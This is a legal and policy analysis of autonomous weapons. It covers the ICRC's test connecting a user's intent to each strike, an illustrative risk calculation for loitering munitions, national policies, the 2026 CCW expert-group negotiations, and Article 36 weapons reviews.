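If a reusable armed drone destroys six tanks over two days after a single activation, the ICRC would count six attacks. It counts one attack each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, even if the weapon fires several times at once, and it considers every one of these attacks to begin at activation. This fits its view that users must judge every possible strike before activation. Boulanin and colleagues also say the attack starts at activation, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on, whether or not the sensors have found it. Some lawyers say it starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target, which would mean that a weapon could search for two days before any attack began.

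The ICRC lets users weigh the advantage of several strikes together if the strikes belong to one limited operation. Its example is a set of loitering munitions sent against enemy radars as part of a larger air attack on the same air-defence system. If the strikes are not related in this way, each must be justified by its own advantage.

Roff and Moyes worry about how far people could stretch this. The law does not fix how long a single attack may last or how far apart its targets may be, and a commander knows less about each target as the attack grows. Roff and Moyes would not allow a weapon to go from one attack to another without a new human order. Under their rule, the drone would have to stop after the first tank unless all six were close enough together to form one target, such as a column on a road.

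For the ethical test, it seems safer to treat each strike as its own attack, because a good reason to hit one tank on Monday may not justify hitting another on Wednesday. But users should add up the risk over the whole activation. Otherwise they can make almost any risk look small by dividing it into enough pieces.

### Direct and close

The ICRC defined neither adjective, but its examples suggest that directness is about what comes between the decision and the effect, such as software that selects the target, while closeness is about how much can change in the meantime.

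A cruise missile's strike is directly connected to its user's decision, because a person chose the target and nothing selects a different one on the way. The connection may not be very close, since a bus could stop outside the target building during an hour's flight. The ICRC's contrast between a ten-minute flight and a two-day loiter is about closeness, because the software may select the target in the same way in both cases.

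| Weapon | What comes between decision and effect | What can change in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile aimed at a chosen building | Guidance to a place that a person selected | Conditions at one known place during the flight |
| Autonomous munition that searches for ten minutes | Software that selects a target | Fairly little, if someone has just examined the area |
| The same munition loitering for two days | Software that selects a target | Traffic, weather, the front line and the reason for the attack |

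Boulanin and colleagues describe autonomy as creating distance in time, space and understanding. Time and space relate mainly to closeness, because more can change during a longer mission over a larger area. Understanding relates more to directness. When a machine-learning system picks the target for reasons nobody can explain, the user cannot follow a step that decides the outcome. The user's physical distance from the target matters less than either of these. An officer watching the target from another continent can have a closer connection to a strike than one who launched a munition from the next hill two days ago.

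Shorter missions and smaller areas make the connection between intent and consequences closer, but not more direct. It becomes more direct only if a person chooses the target, or at least approves it after real consideration. Closeness is easier to put into numbers than directness.

### A worked example

Suppose a loitering munition searches for armoured vehicles and carries one warhead. Some vehicles it must not strike, such as armoured ambulances and tracked excavators, resemble its targets. These protected lookalikes enter the search area at a rate *r* of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour, and the munition wrongly matches a fraction *f* of 0.05 of them to its target profile. Both numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real weapon or place.

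The expected number of wrong matches, *L*, is then:

*L* = *r* × area × hours × *f*

For 4 square kilometres and ten minutes (a sixth of an hour), *L* is 0.02 × 4 × 1/6 × 0.05, or about 0.00067. If wrong matches occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of such events. The chance of no wrong matches is e^(−*L*), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*L*).

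| Search area | Time active | Lookalikes expected to enter | Expected wrong matches (*L*) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 square km | 10 minutes | 0.013 | 0.00067 | 0.07% |
| 4 square km | 48 hours | 3.84 | 0.192 | 17.5% |
| 100 square km | 48 hours | 96 | 4.8 | 99.2% |

The munition correctly rejects 95% of the lookalikes it meets in every row, and only the number it meets changes. On the ten-minute mission it will probably meet none, so its error rate hardly matters. On the largest mission it meets so many that a wrong match is almost certain. To reduce that probability from 99.2% to 1% through better recognition alone, over the same area and time, *f* would have to fall from one in twenty to about one in 9,500.

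An *L* of 4.8 is the number of wrong matches to expect if the munition could keep searching and reporting without striking anything. In practice, a munition with one warhead can strike only once, and it might hit a real tank before it met most of the lookalikes. The percentages are therefore the chances of a wrong match if nothing ends the mission early.

Military analysts have long used this kind of calculation. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) multiplied the density of objects that could fool a munition by the chance that it would attack one when it met one, which gave a rate of false attacks per square kilometre. The chance of avoiding all false attacks fell exponentially as the munition searched more ground. When a munition had to find a single target in 50 square kilometres, its chance of success began to drop quickly once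 the rate passed about 0.01. Jacques was mostly concerned with munitions wasted on the wrong objects, though he noted that the method could also estimate harm to civilian vehicles. His formula suits a munition that sweeps over each piece of ground once, but it can be adapted to one that stays over the same ground by counting arrivals per hour.

The fraction *f* depends partly on the sensor setting that a planner or designer chooses. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) describes a way to set the highest acceptable chance of a false attack and then look for the sensor setting that would find the most targets within that limit. In one example, a munition searches for a single target in an area where it would pass an average of 25 false ones. With no limit, the best fixed setting gave a 53.5% chance of attacking the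 target and a 31.8% chance of attacking something else. Capping the chance of a false attack at 20% reduced the chance of attacking the target to 48.3%. At a more sensitive setting, a munition attacks more tanks but also more ambulances, so a figure for *f* means little unless the reviewer knows which setting the munition will use.

The example also shows why risk has to be added up over the whole activation. Forty-eight hours contain 288 ten-minute periods. Someone who treated each period over the smaller area as a separate attack could truthfully report a risk of 0.07% for each one, but the munition would still have a 17.5% chance of at least one wrong match over the full 48 hours.

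### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only vehicles that enter after activation. An excavator already parked in the area adds a 5% chance of a wrong match, which is 75 times the figure for the whole ten-minute mission. The 0.07% is therefore accurate only if someone has just checked that no lookalikes are there. The formula also assumes that the munition assesses each entering vehicle exactly once. A single munition could not watch all of 100 square kilometres continuously, so it would miss some vehicles, but if it kept returning to the same vehicle, it would have several chances to make a wrong match.

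The rate at which protected lookalikes arrive can also change. Suppose shelling drives people onto the roads, and lookalikes arrive a hundred times as often during just one of the 48 hours. The chance of a wrong match over 4 square kilometres rises from 17.5% to about 44%. Kish and colleagues can allow for changing rates by adding up the risk moment by moment, but the planner still has to know roughly how the rates will change. The risk also depends on the kind of target and the terrain. Jacques expected far fewer false attacks from a munition searching for a missile launcher in the desert than from one searching for a command van near a highway junction.

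The munition's own settings may also change. When Kish and colleagues let the sensor threshold vary during the flight and set no limit on false attacks, the best strategy was to accept weaker and weaker matches as time ran out, which they called a "go for broke" tactic. A user told that *f* was 5% would be badly wrong about the last few minutes.

Errors may not be independent either. For example, an unusual ground temperature, present on one mission in twenty, might make the munition match every protected lookalike it meets, while on other missions it matches none. Over 4 square kilometres and 48 hours, the average number of wrong matches would still be 0.192, and the chance of at least one would fall to about 4.9%. But all the wrong matches would occur on those few missions, and if a commander launched ten munitions in those conditions, all ten would probably make the same mistake. Jacques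 expected strongly correlated behaviour from munitions that follow the same path in the same direction, and recommended varying their paths and angles of approach.

Deception is the hardest of these problems to express as a rate. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because an enemy will try to hack, spoof or otherwise mislead them. An opponent who learns what the sensors respond to can put a false heat source on a civilian truck, or park tanks among excavators. Even many peacetime trials might then provide little evidence about *f*, and establishing a credible value is a job for weapons review.

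### Why a low figure is not enough

Boulanin and colleagues require the user to be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects in the particular surroundings, and to exercise judgement and intent in the particular attack. *L* is evidence only about the first requirement. If *r* is zero, the formula gives a risk of zero for any area and any length of time. A munition could therefore circle over an empty desert for a year with a calculated risk of zero, even if its user had no reason to destroy whichever tank eventually drove past.

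The formula also counts every strike on a genuine target as a success. Hitting a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender would not add to *L*, because the tank still matches the profile. The ICRC's hypothetical weapon that recognises enemy combatants without error would have an *L* of zero, but the objection to it would still apply.

The formula also cannot set the acceptable level of risk. It gives the same result whether the lookalikes are empty excavators or ambulances full of wounded people, and it does not include what the attack is meant to achieve. Boulanin and colleagues report that many experts accept statistical tools as an aid to judging proportionality but do not think these tools can replace the person who makes the judgement.

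High figures are more informative than low ones. If a user knows that the munition has a 99.2% chance of matching at least one protected vehicle and activates it anyway, they can hardly claim that its likely effects follow their intention to destroy tanks. If the chance is 0.07%, the user has met one condition but still has to give a reason for the attack.

### A checklist

Separate questions keep weaknesses visible that a single score could hide. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) combines similar ratings into a score for cyber weapons. It rates how well the state that deploys a system understands it, can predict and override it, and can audit its decisions afterwards, as well as how much time the state has to intervene. The rating for time depends on the interval between when the deployer can observe an action and when the action becomes irreversible. It runs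 from 0 if there is no interval to 1 if the interval lasts hours or more. The paper then weights and combines the ratings, but reports finding no published study from which to take the weights. In a weighted total, excellent record-keeping could also make up for having no time to stop a strike.

A reviewer can ask the following questions about a typical planned use, and a commander can ask them about a particular attack. A user who cannot answer one of them should narrow the mission, get more information or choose another weapon.

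1. Who is the last person able to change the settings or refuse to activate the weapon, and can that person explain why the attack is needed?
2. What type of target may the weapon strike, in what area and between what times?
3. Would the reason for the attack still hold for the latest strike the weapon could make, and for the one nearest to civilians?
4. Does a person or software select the individual target, and can the user explain what the software responds to?
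5. What else could match the target profile, how many such objects are in the area now, and how many might arrive?
6. What is the chance of at least one wrong match over the whole activation, where do the rates come from, and what happens to the result if they are ten times worse?
7. What harm to people nearby, and what later harm, could the user reasonably foresee or find out about?
8. How many strikes can follow from one activation, and what ends the weapon's authority to make them?
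9. What change in circumstances would make the user call off the attack, who would notice it, and could they still stop the weapon?
10. Will the weapon strike people, or objects with people inside, and who has considered whether there is a reason to kill them in these circumstances?

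## What existing and proposed rules require

No treaty contains the ICRC's test, but governments have written their own rules for autonomous weapons, and in September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on provisions that a future treaty might contain. These texts have much in common with the test, including some of its vocabulary, but differ from it mainly in how much thought the user must give to each attack.

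### National policies

In August 2018, a few months after the ICRC's report came out, the United States gave the expert group a working paper on human-machine interaction. The paper also started from human intent, and its main question was whether machines help commanders and operators carry out their intentions. It described the practical task as preventing unintended engagements by testing weapons until they perform as expected, training the people who use them, and giving operators controls they can readily understand.

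On this view, autonomy can help a weapon do what its user intends, because a munition that steers itself is more likely than an unguided one to hit the tank its user aimed at. The paper also distinguished judgement over the use of force from control of the weapon, since an operator might control every function and still approve strikes by reflex. It proposed no fixed level of judgement because the appropriate level would vary with the weapon and the mission.

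The Pentagon applies similar ideas to its weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator.

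The directive also covers some side effects. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and the definition includes unacceptable collateral damage. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks.

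This policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. By late September the government had not published an update to the January 2023 version, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua article that relays reporting by *The Washington Post*.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a UK Ministry of Defence policy from June 2022, requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits of its operation beforehand.

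| Part of the ICRC test | US directive (2023) | UK policy (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's intent | The intentions of commanders and operators | Human involvement suited to the context |
| A direct and close connection | Appropriate judgement, and engagements within the intended time and area | Live supervision, or limits that someone sets in advance |
| Eventual consequences | Few unintended engagements, including unacceptable collateral damage | Compliance with the law |
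| A specific attack | No separate human decision on each target | No separate human decision on each target |

The last row matters most. Suppose a general orders the destruction of all enemy armour in a province over the next two days, and a staff officer sends out munitions programmed with that area and period. Every munition recognises tanks correctly, hits what it aims at and shuts down on time. The weapons have done what the directive requires of them, because they carried out the general's intention where and when the general wanted. But one tank struck on the second afternoon may have been withdrawing from the war altogether. The order covered it, although nobody had considered whether there was still a reason to destroy it.

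The American approach compares the weapon's behaviour with the order, so a reliable system can satisfy it even when the order is very broad. The ICRC's test instead compares each strike with the user's reasons for using force. Better engineering can make a weapon follow its order more closely, but it does little to fix an order that is too general.

An order does not breach the directive merely by being broad, though a commander exercising appropriate judgement might well decide that two days is too long, and the duty to follow the law of war could rule out the mission anyway. The UK wording also largely permits broad orders, since the limits set in advance could be wide. One advantage of the US directive is that testers can check much of what it requires before anyone uses the weapon in combat, whereas the user's reasons for a particular strike are harder to check beforehand.

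Other governments want even less detail in international rules. Russia told a UN meeting in September 2026 that human control is important but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves, according to the transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, however, Austria wanted people to stay in control of autonomous weapons at all times and warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

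### What the UN expert group agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", which are provisions that states could later put into a treaty or a weaker agreement. These provisions are not law. According to a UN transcript of the final day, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new obligations.

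Under paragraph 25, the text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch explained that this depends on what a system can do, not what its designers built it for.

His explanation of another phrase, "specific group of targets", nearly addresses how specific a user's intent must be. He said it means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they name only a class of target and the system selects which members to attack, the weapon still fits the description. The text would therefore seem to cover a munition that searches for any tank in a valley, but not one sent against a column of tanks that a commander has identified. The ICRC's test seems to draw a similar line, because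 the commander probably had a reason to attack that particular column.

The description is less clear about where a weapon system ends. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that a June draft covered only components that were "functionally integrated". The adopted version refers to weapons and technological components "operating together", which in den Bosch said means the same thing. Sari doubts this. In a network, one sensor may find the target, separate software may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike it, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. States might then have to extend the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons to equipment that is not a weapon. A changing network is also a problem for the ICRC's test, since users can hardly follow what happens between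 their decision and its effect if they do not know which parts of the network will be involved.

#### Effects that users can anticipate and limit

The provision closest to the ICRC's test is the prohibition in paragraph 32 of the July draft. An earlier version, in the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), prohibits the use of these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use. On the last day of the talks, Türkiye still listed paragraph 32 among the provisions that state what governments "must" do, and said it understood all of these provisions to reflect existing obligations.

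Several parts of the wording match the test. They concern effects, so a weapon does not satisfy the wording just by functioning as designed. They also refer to the circumstances of use, which a general certificate from the manufacturer cannot cover. Users must be able to limit the effects as well as anticipate them. Correctly expecting a munition to kill everyone on a crowded road does not make the attack permissible.

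However, the prohibition does not require the user to have a reason for the strike. The largest mission in the earlier worked example could hardly satisfy paragraph 32, because a wrong match was almost certain. But the munition that circles over an empty desert for a year might easily satisfy it, even if its user has no reason to destroy the tank that turns up.

The phrase about what IHL requires also ties the prohibition to existing law. Under the ICRC's (2026) reading of that law, a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal, if machine learning lets its functioning change after activation so that the user cannot understand or predict its output. Paragraph 32 would help by stating this consequence plainly for autonomous weapons, even if it adds no new rule.

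#### Human judgement and control

Paragraph 36 of the July draft required human judgement and control and listed four measures, (a) to (d), for implementing them. The ICRC asked states to keep all of this detail. According to in den Bosch's summary, the adopted report keeps the requirement and describes how people exercise judgement and control and which measures are relevant. The requirement's stated purpose is to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict.

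That purpose is narrower than the ICRC's ethical one, because users have enough control to meet it if they can be confident that every possible strike will be lawful.

Even so, states found it hard to agree on the requirement. In 2025 the United States opposed combining judgement and control "in a single package", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It argued that states would interpret a single standard differently, and that the group should instead spell out the existing requirements of IHL and specific measures for meeting them. Austria replied that the phrase did not go far beyond concepts already in the law. The American concern has some basis, since states can accept a word like "appropriate" while disagreeing about what it means, although the Pentagon's own directive uses that word too.

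Small changes in wording matter a great deal in the provisions on mission limits. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes a January draft under which a weapon could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Some participants were uneasy about the machine-learning language around this, including the word "significantly". In September Türkiye recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. It also said that control and judgement need not mean constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

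Authorised parameters can keep the user's intent connected to the strike if they cover a small area for a short time, but they do this much less well if they cover a province for a week. Türkiye's reading permits both, so paragraph 36 would need to limit the parameters, or impose a duty to reconsider them, to come close to the ICRC's test.

The January draft also replaced "user" with "operator" in its description of the weapons. The change matters because the ICRC's term "user" includes the commander who planned the attack, while an operator may know only how to start the mission. When explaining paragraph 25, In den Bosch mentioned people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, so the group was still considering people other than the operator.

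#### What the group removed on the last day

Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required these weapons to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. In the ICRC's view, it worked with paragraph 32 to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Traceability and explainability also help investigators understand, after a strike, how the weapon selected its target.

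American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the final 15 hours and deleted wording that required weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, according to Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, which also draws on the *Washington Post* report. Tan adds that they removed a reference to ethical considerations. The changes came in a closed session without cameras or civil society observers. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

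The loss is serious but not total, because the rule in paragraph 32 still implies some predictability. Nobody can anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. In den Bosch said that the adopted risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But this leaves more to interpretation than an explicit demand for reliability would. A state could say that it understands a weapon that fails one time in ten, whereas under an explicit demand the state would at least have to defend that failure rate.

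IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the two countries also forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by artificial intelligence. Of everything they removed, this requirement was the closest to the ICRC's idea of a human decision on a specific attack and the hardest to reconcile with autonomous weapons. If somebody has to approve each target before the strike, the weapon no longer selects and attacks on its own. Governments that want to keep such weapons therefore had a reason to resist the requirement, unless it meant only that people should review the types of target beforehand.

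The objection to "predictable" and "reliable" is more puzzling, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires weapons to function as anticipated and to complete engagements as their users intended. Tan notes that several parts of the directive resemble text the group cut. A government may accept a standard for its own forces but not want other states to hold it to that standard, particularly while it is rewriting the policy.

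Austria complained that the outcome was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute. It still considered the text a solid basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also described the report as sufficient for starting negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

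### The two provisions the ICRC wants added

Even before these deletions, the ICRC thought the July draft was missing two important rules. It proposed a new paragraph, 35 *bis*, to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way.

The ICRC's reasons go beyond mistaken identity on the battlefield. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not seriously endanger wounded or surrendering soldiers. Using them could also breach the rule against denying quarter (refusing to take prisoners). If states develop them for war, police forces may later acquire them. Human rights law generally allows the police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which is hardly possible to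 judge from a general target profile. The ICRC also warned that armed groups, criminals or terrorists might obtain and modify the weapons.

The other addition, 36(b) *bis*, would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC wanted to restore this restriction, which had appeared in earlier versions of the group's text. It gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be a lawful target when a commander activates the weapon but a protected civilian object by the time the weapon strikes. A warship is much less likely to change status in that time.

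Both provisions would keep autonomous weapons away from targets where a weak connection between intent and consequences could do the most harm, but neither would make users form an intention about each attack. Lawyers could check compliance by looking at the target profile, which is easier than examining a commander's reasons. Some ethical objections would remain, because a tank is still a military object after the reason for destroying it has gone.

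In den Bosch mentioned neither addition when summarizing the adopted elements. Russia, whose agreement the group needed, said it saw no convincing case for extra prohibitions or restrictions.

### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the group's work. Many wanted to start negotiating a legally binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push, according to the legal news service Jurist, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Supporters argued that governments had not designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting decisions.

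The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. In September it had also said that they had big advantages that could significantly reduce the negative impact of their use. This resembles the argument from better results, and Russia would likewise have to show that the advantages depend on the kinds of autonomy a treaty would restrict. Türkiye had also opposed using the group's work as a step towards binding rules.

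The CCW decides by consensus, so majority support was not enough to adopt a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the week. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support at first, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what the term meant. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed.

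The decision of 21 November gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will then recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a "significant step forward". It goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked the group only for elements of an instrument. But any member state can block a binding text in 2028, and the new mandate does not require the group to include limits on time, area or type of target.

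Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to look outside the CCW. Governments went outside it to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They agreed on stronger rules that way, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

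## Weapons review: testing the connection before fielding

Most states already have a legal duty to examine a new weapon before their forces use it, whatever the expert group produces by 2028. Reviewers can find out whether users will be able to foresee what the weapon does, and they can limit or reject it if not. They cannot judge a particular attack, because nobody has planned one yet.

### What Article 36 requires

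Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the protocol or any other international law that binds that state. During the negotiations, some governments proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The proposal found little support, so each state reviews its own weapons.

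More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. It is less clear whether the duty binds other states as customary law, which applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, sees two obstacles to concluding that it does. Many parties probably do not comply, and the only two non-parties that he lists as holding reviews, the United States and Israel, do not describe them as a customary duty. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them obligatory.

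The ICRC bases a similar duty on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees that the article requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield. However, the review would cover only IHL, and the duty to conduct it would begin much later than under Article 36, which applies as soon as a state starts studying a weapon.

The timing of a review matters a good deal for autonomous weapons. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), which describes an Australian approach, notes that reviews typically happen late in acquisition and recommends starting them during design. A reviewer who first sees a munition after it is built can shorten its permitted flight time but can hardly add a radio link to recall it.

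Article 36 prescribes no method. Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, describes the traditional steps in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024):

1. Decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare that needs a review.
2. Check whether any specific rule bans or restricts it.
3. Check it against the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects.
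4. Apply any national policy that goes further than the law.

Reviewers who follow these steps consider the weapon's normal or expected use. They usually leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander, since these depend on the circumstances of each attack. That works for a rifle, because a soldier decides whom to shoot. With an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that decision, so asking whether the weapon could ever be lawful is not enough. A reviewer who knows that the loitering munition in the earlier worked example could attack lawfully in an empty desert still knows very little about whether it could do so in a valley with ambulances.

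Copeland therefore proposes an additional "functional review" of the software. Reviewers identify the targeting functions the software performs, the legal rules that govern each function and the standard of compliance they will demand. They then examine performance data and decide how much human control each function needs. Australia added this step to its guide in 2024 and planned to test it over the next 12 to 24 months.

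### Defining the system and its use

Reviewers of the same loitering munition first have to decide what the review covers. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a targeting sensor needs consideration if a state acquires it as a critical component of a missile system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system, because one uninterrupted chain runs from identifying a projectile to intercepting it. By the same reasoning, a review of the munition has to cover the airframe, the warhead and the parts that choose what to hit, including its recognition software and any other drone that sends it targets.

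Reviewers also need a realistic account of the intended use, more specific than "attacking enemy armour". It should give the types of vehicle, the terrain, the longest flight, the largest search area and the civilian activity that users can expect there. Because reviewers do not have to consider every possible misuse, people may be tempted to describe the expected use narrowly. If commanders will in practice launch the munition near towns, that is part of its expected use, even if the purchasing documents mention only open country.

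The reviewers can then ask which human judgements the software replaces. For this munition the answers might look like this:

| What the munition does | What a person would otherwise judge | What the reviewers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a vehicle to its target profile | Whether this is a tank or an excavator | How often it makes a wrong match, and in what conditions |
| Picks one of several matches | Which vehicle matters most, and which is furthest from civilians | What rule the software follows |
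| Starts its attack | Whether the crew is surrendering or a bus has just stopped nearby | Whether the sensors can detect either |
| Continues searching | Whether there is still a reason to attack | What ends the search, and who can end it sooner |

The gaps in this table largely determine the conditions of use. If the munition cannot recognise a surrendering crew or detect a bus, the only protection is to use it where neither is likely to appear, and soon enough after someone has checked the area for that check to still be valid. No sensor can detect that there is no longer a reason to attack, so a time limit or a person has to stop the attack.

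### What test results can establish

Suppose a weapon makes an error in a fraction *p* of trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without an error is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small error rates the solution is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. If the true error rate were any higher, an error-free run of length *n* would occur less than one time in twenty.

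A system with a 5% error rate has about a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of completing 59 trials without an error, and one with a 1% error rate has just under a 5% chance of completing 299. So 59 trials without an error support a claim that the rate is below 5%, and 299 support a claim that it is below 1%. A single error considerably increases the number of trials needed to support either claim.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
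|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

These numbers are hard to reach for long missions, where they are most needed. The largest mission in the worked example would have required a false-match rate of about one in 9,500. To support that rate, testers would need roughly 28,500 encounters with protected lookalikes without a false match.

The trials also have to match the conditions in which the munition will be used. A hundred successful attacks on tanks provide no evidence about how it will respond to ambulances. The bound on the error rate applies only to conditions like those tested, and Copeland wants test scenarios to vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation because a system may perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. If the munition is meant for six kinds of environment and the reviewers want to rule out a 1%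 error rate in each, they need 299 error-free trials in each, or 1,794 in total.

It is also easy to run trials that are not independent. Suppose the ground-temperature fault from the worked example appears on one day in twenty. Testers who fly all 299 trials on the same day have a 95% chance of missing it. If they spread the trials over ten unrelated days, they still have a 60% chance of missing it. They would need 59 such days to bring that below 5%, however many flights they made on each. A test report that gives only the number of flights can therefore be misleading.

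An enemy chooses situations deliberately, so no number of ordinary trials can rule out a trick that nobody tried. Buchan mentions altering a school bus's appearance so that a system classifies it as a military transport vehicle. Reviewers can ask a separate team to spend some weeks trying to fool the munition, but if the team fails, reviewers learn only that this team did not find a way.

Buchan also worries about good results that nobody can explain. A system may distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in tests, but if its developers do not know how it does so, its success may be "more luck than judgement". The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them had this problem. An explanation helps reviewers decide which new surroundings are similar enough to the test conditions for the results to carry over, though the trials are still necessary.

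A state that buys a weapon still has to do its own review, though the seller often holds the best data. The ICRC's 2006 guide, which Buchan quotes, says the state cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's view or another state's evaluation. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can keep performance data from reviewers. It would be sensible for a state to secure access to the data, including data from failed trials, before it signs the purchase contract.

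### What users know and what they can stop

A munition can be quite predictable to its engineers and still surprise the officer who launches it. Buchan, drawing on an article by Copeland, Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, imagines an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and picks its own targets. It distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately when it is moving fast over rough ground in bad weather. He suggests that reviewers give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only where its use can comply with the principle of distinction.

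A commander who hears only that the vehicle passed its review would probably assume that it works in the rain. The commander might sincerely intend to attack only enemy soldiers, but would be relying on a false belief about the weapon.

Reviewers could test whether typical users can predict what a munition will do by asking them, before each trial, to write down what it will attack, what it will leave alone and when it will stop searching. If the users are often wrong, they either need better instructions or should not have the weapon, even if its targeting record is excellent.

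Reviewers must also find out what the user can still stop after launch. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor autonomous weapons and deactivate them in time. Weapons without this feature would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise themselves, and a backup that switches them off once they no longer serve the purpose they were launched for. The ICRC adds that such features do not by themselves fulfil the user's duty to take precautions.

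A stop button is useful only if its command can take effect before the munition strikes. If a stop command takes twenty seconds to reach the munition and take effect, and the final dive lasts ten, the user cannot prevent a strike after the dive has begun. Reviewers should also see what the munition does when an enemy jams the radio link. A munition that continues its attack without the link needs much tighter limits than one that breaks off.

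### Approving, limiting or refusing the weapon

Buchan says technical experts must convince the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may confine the system to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout its use. If such limits are technically impossible or inadequate, the state may have to keep the weapon off the battlefield.

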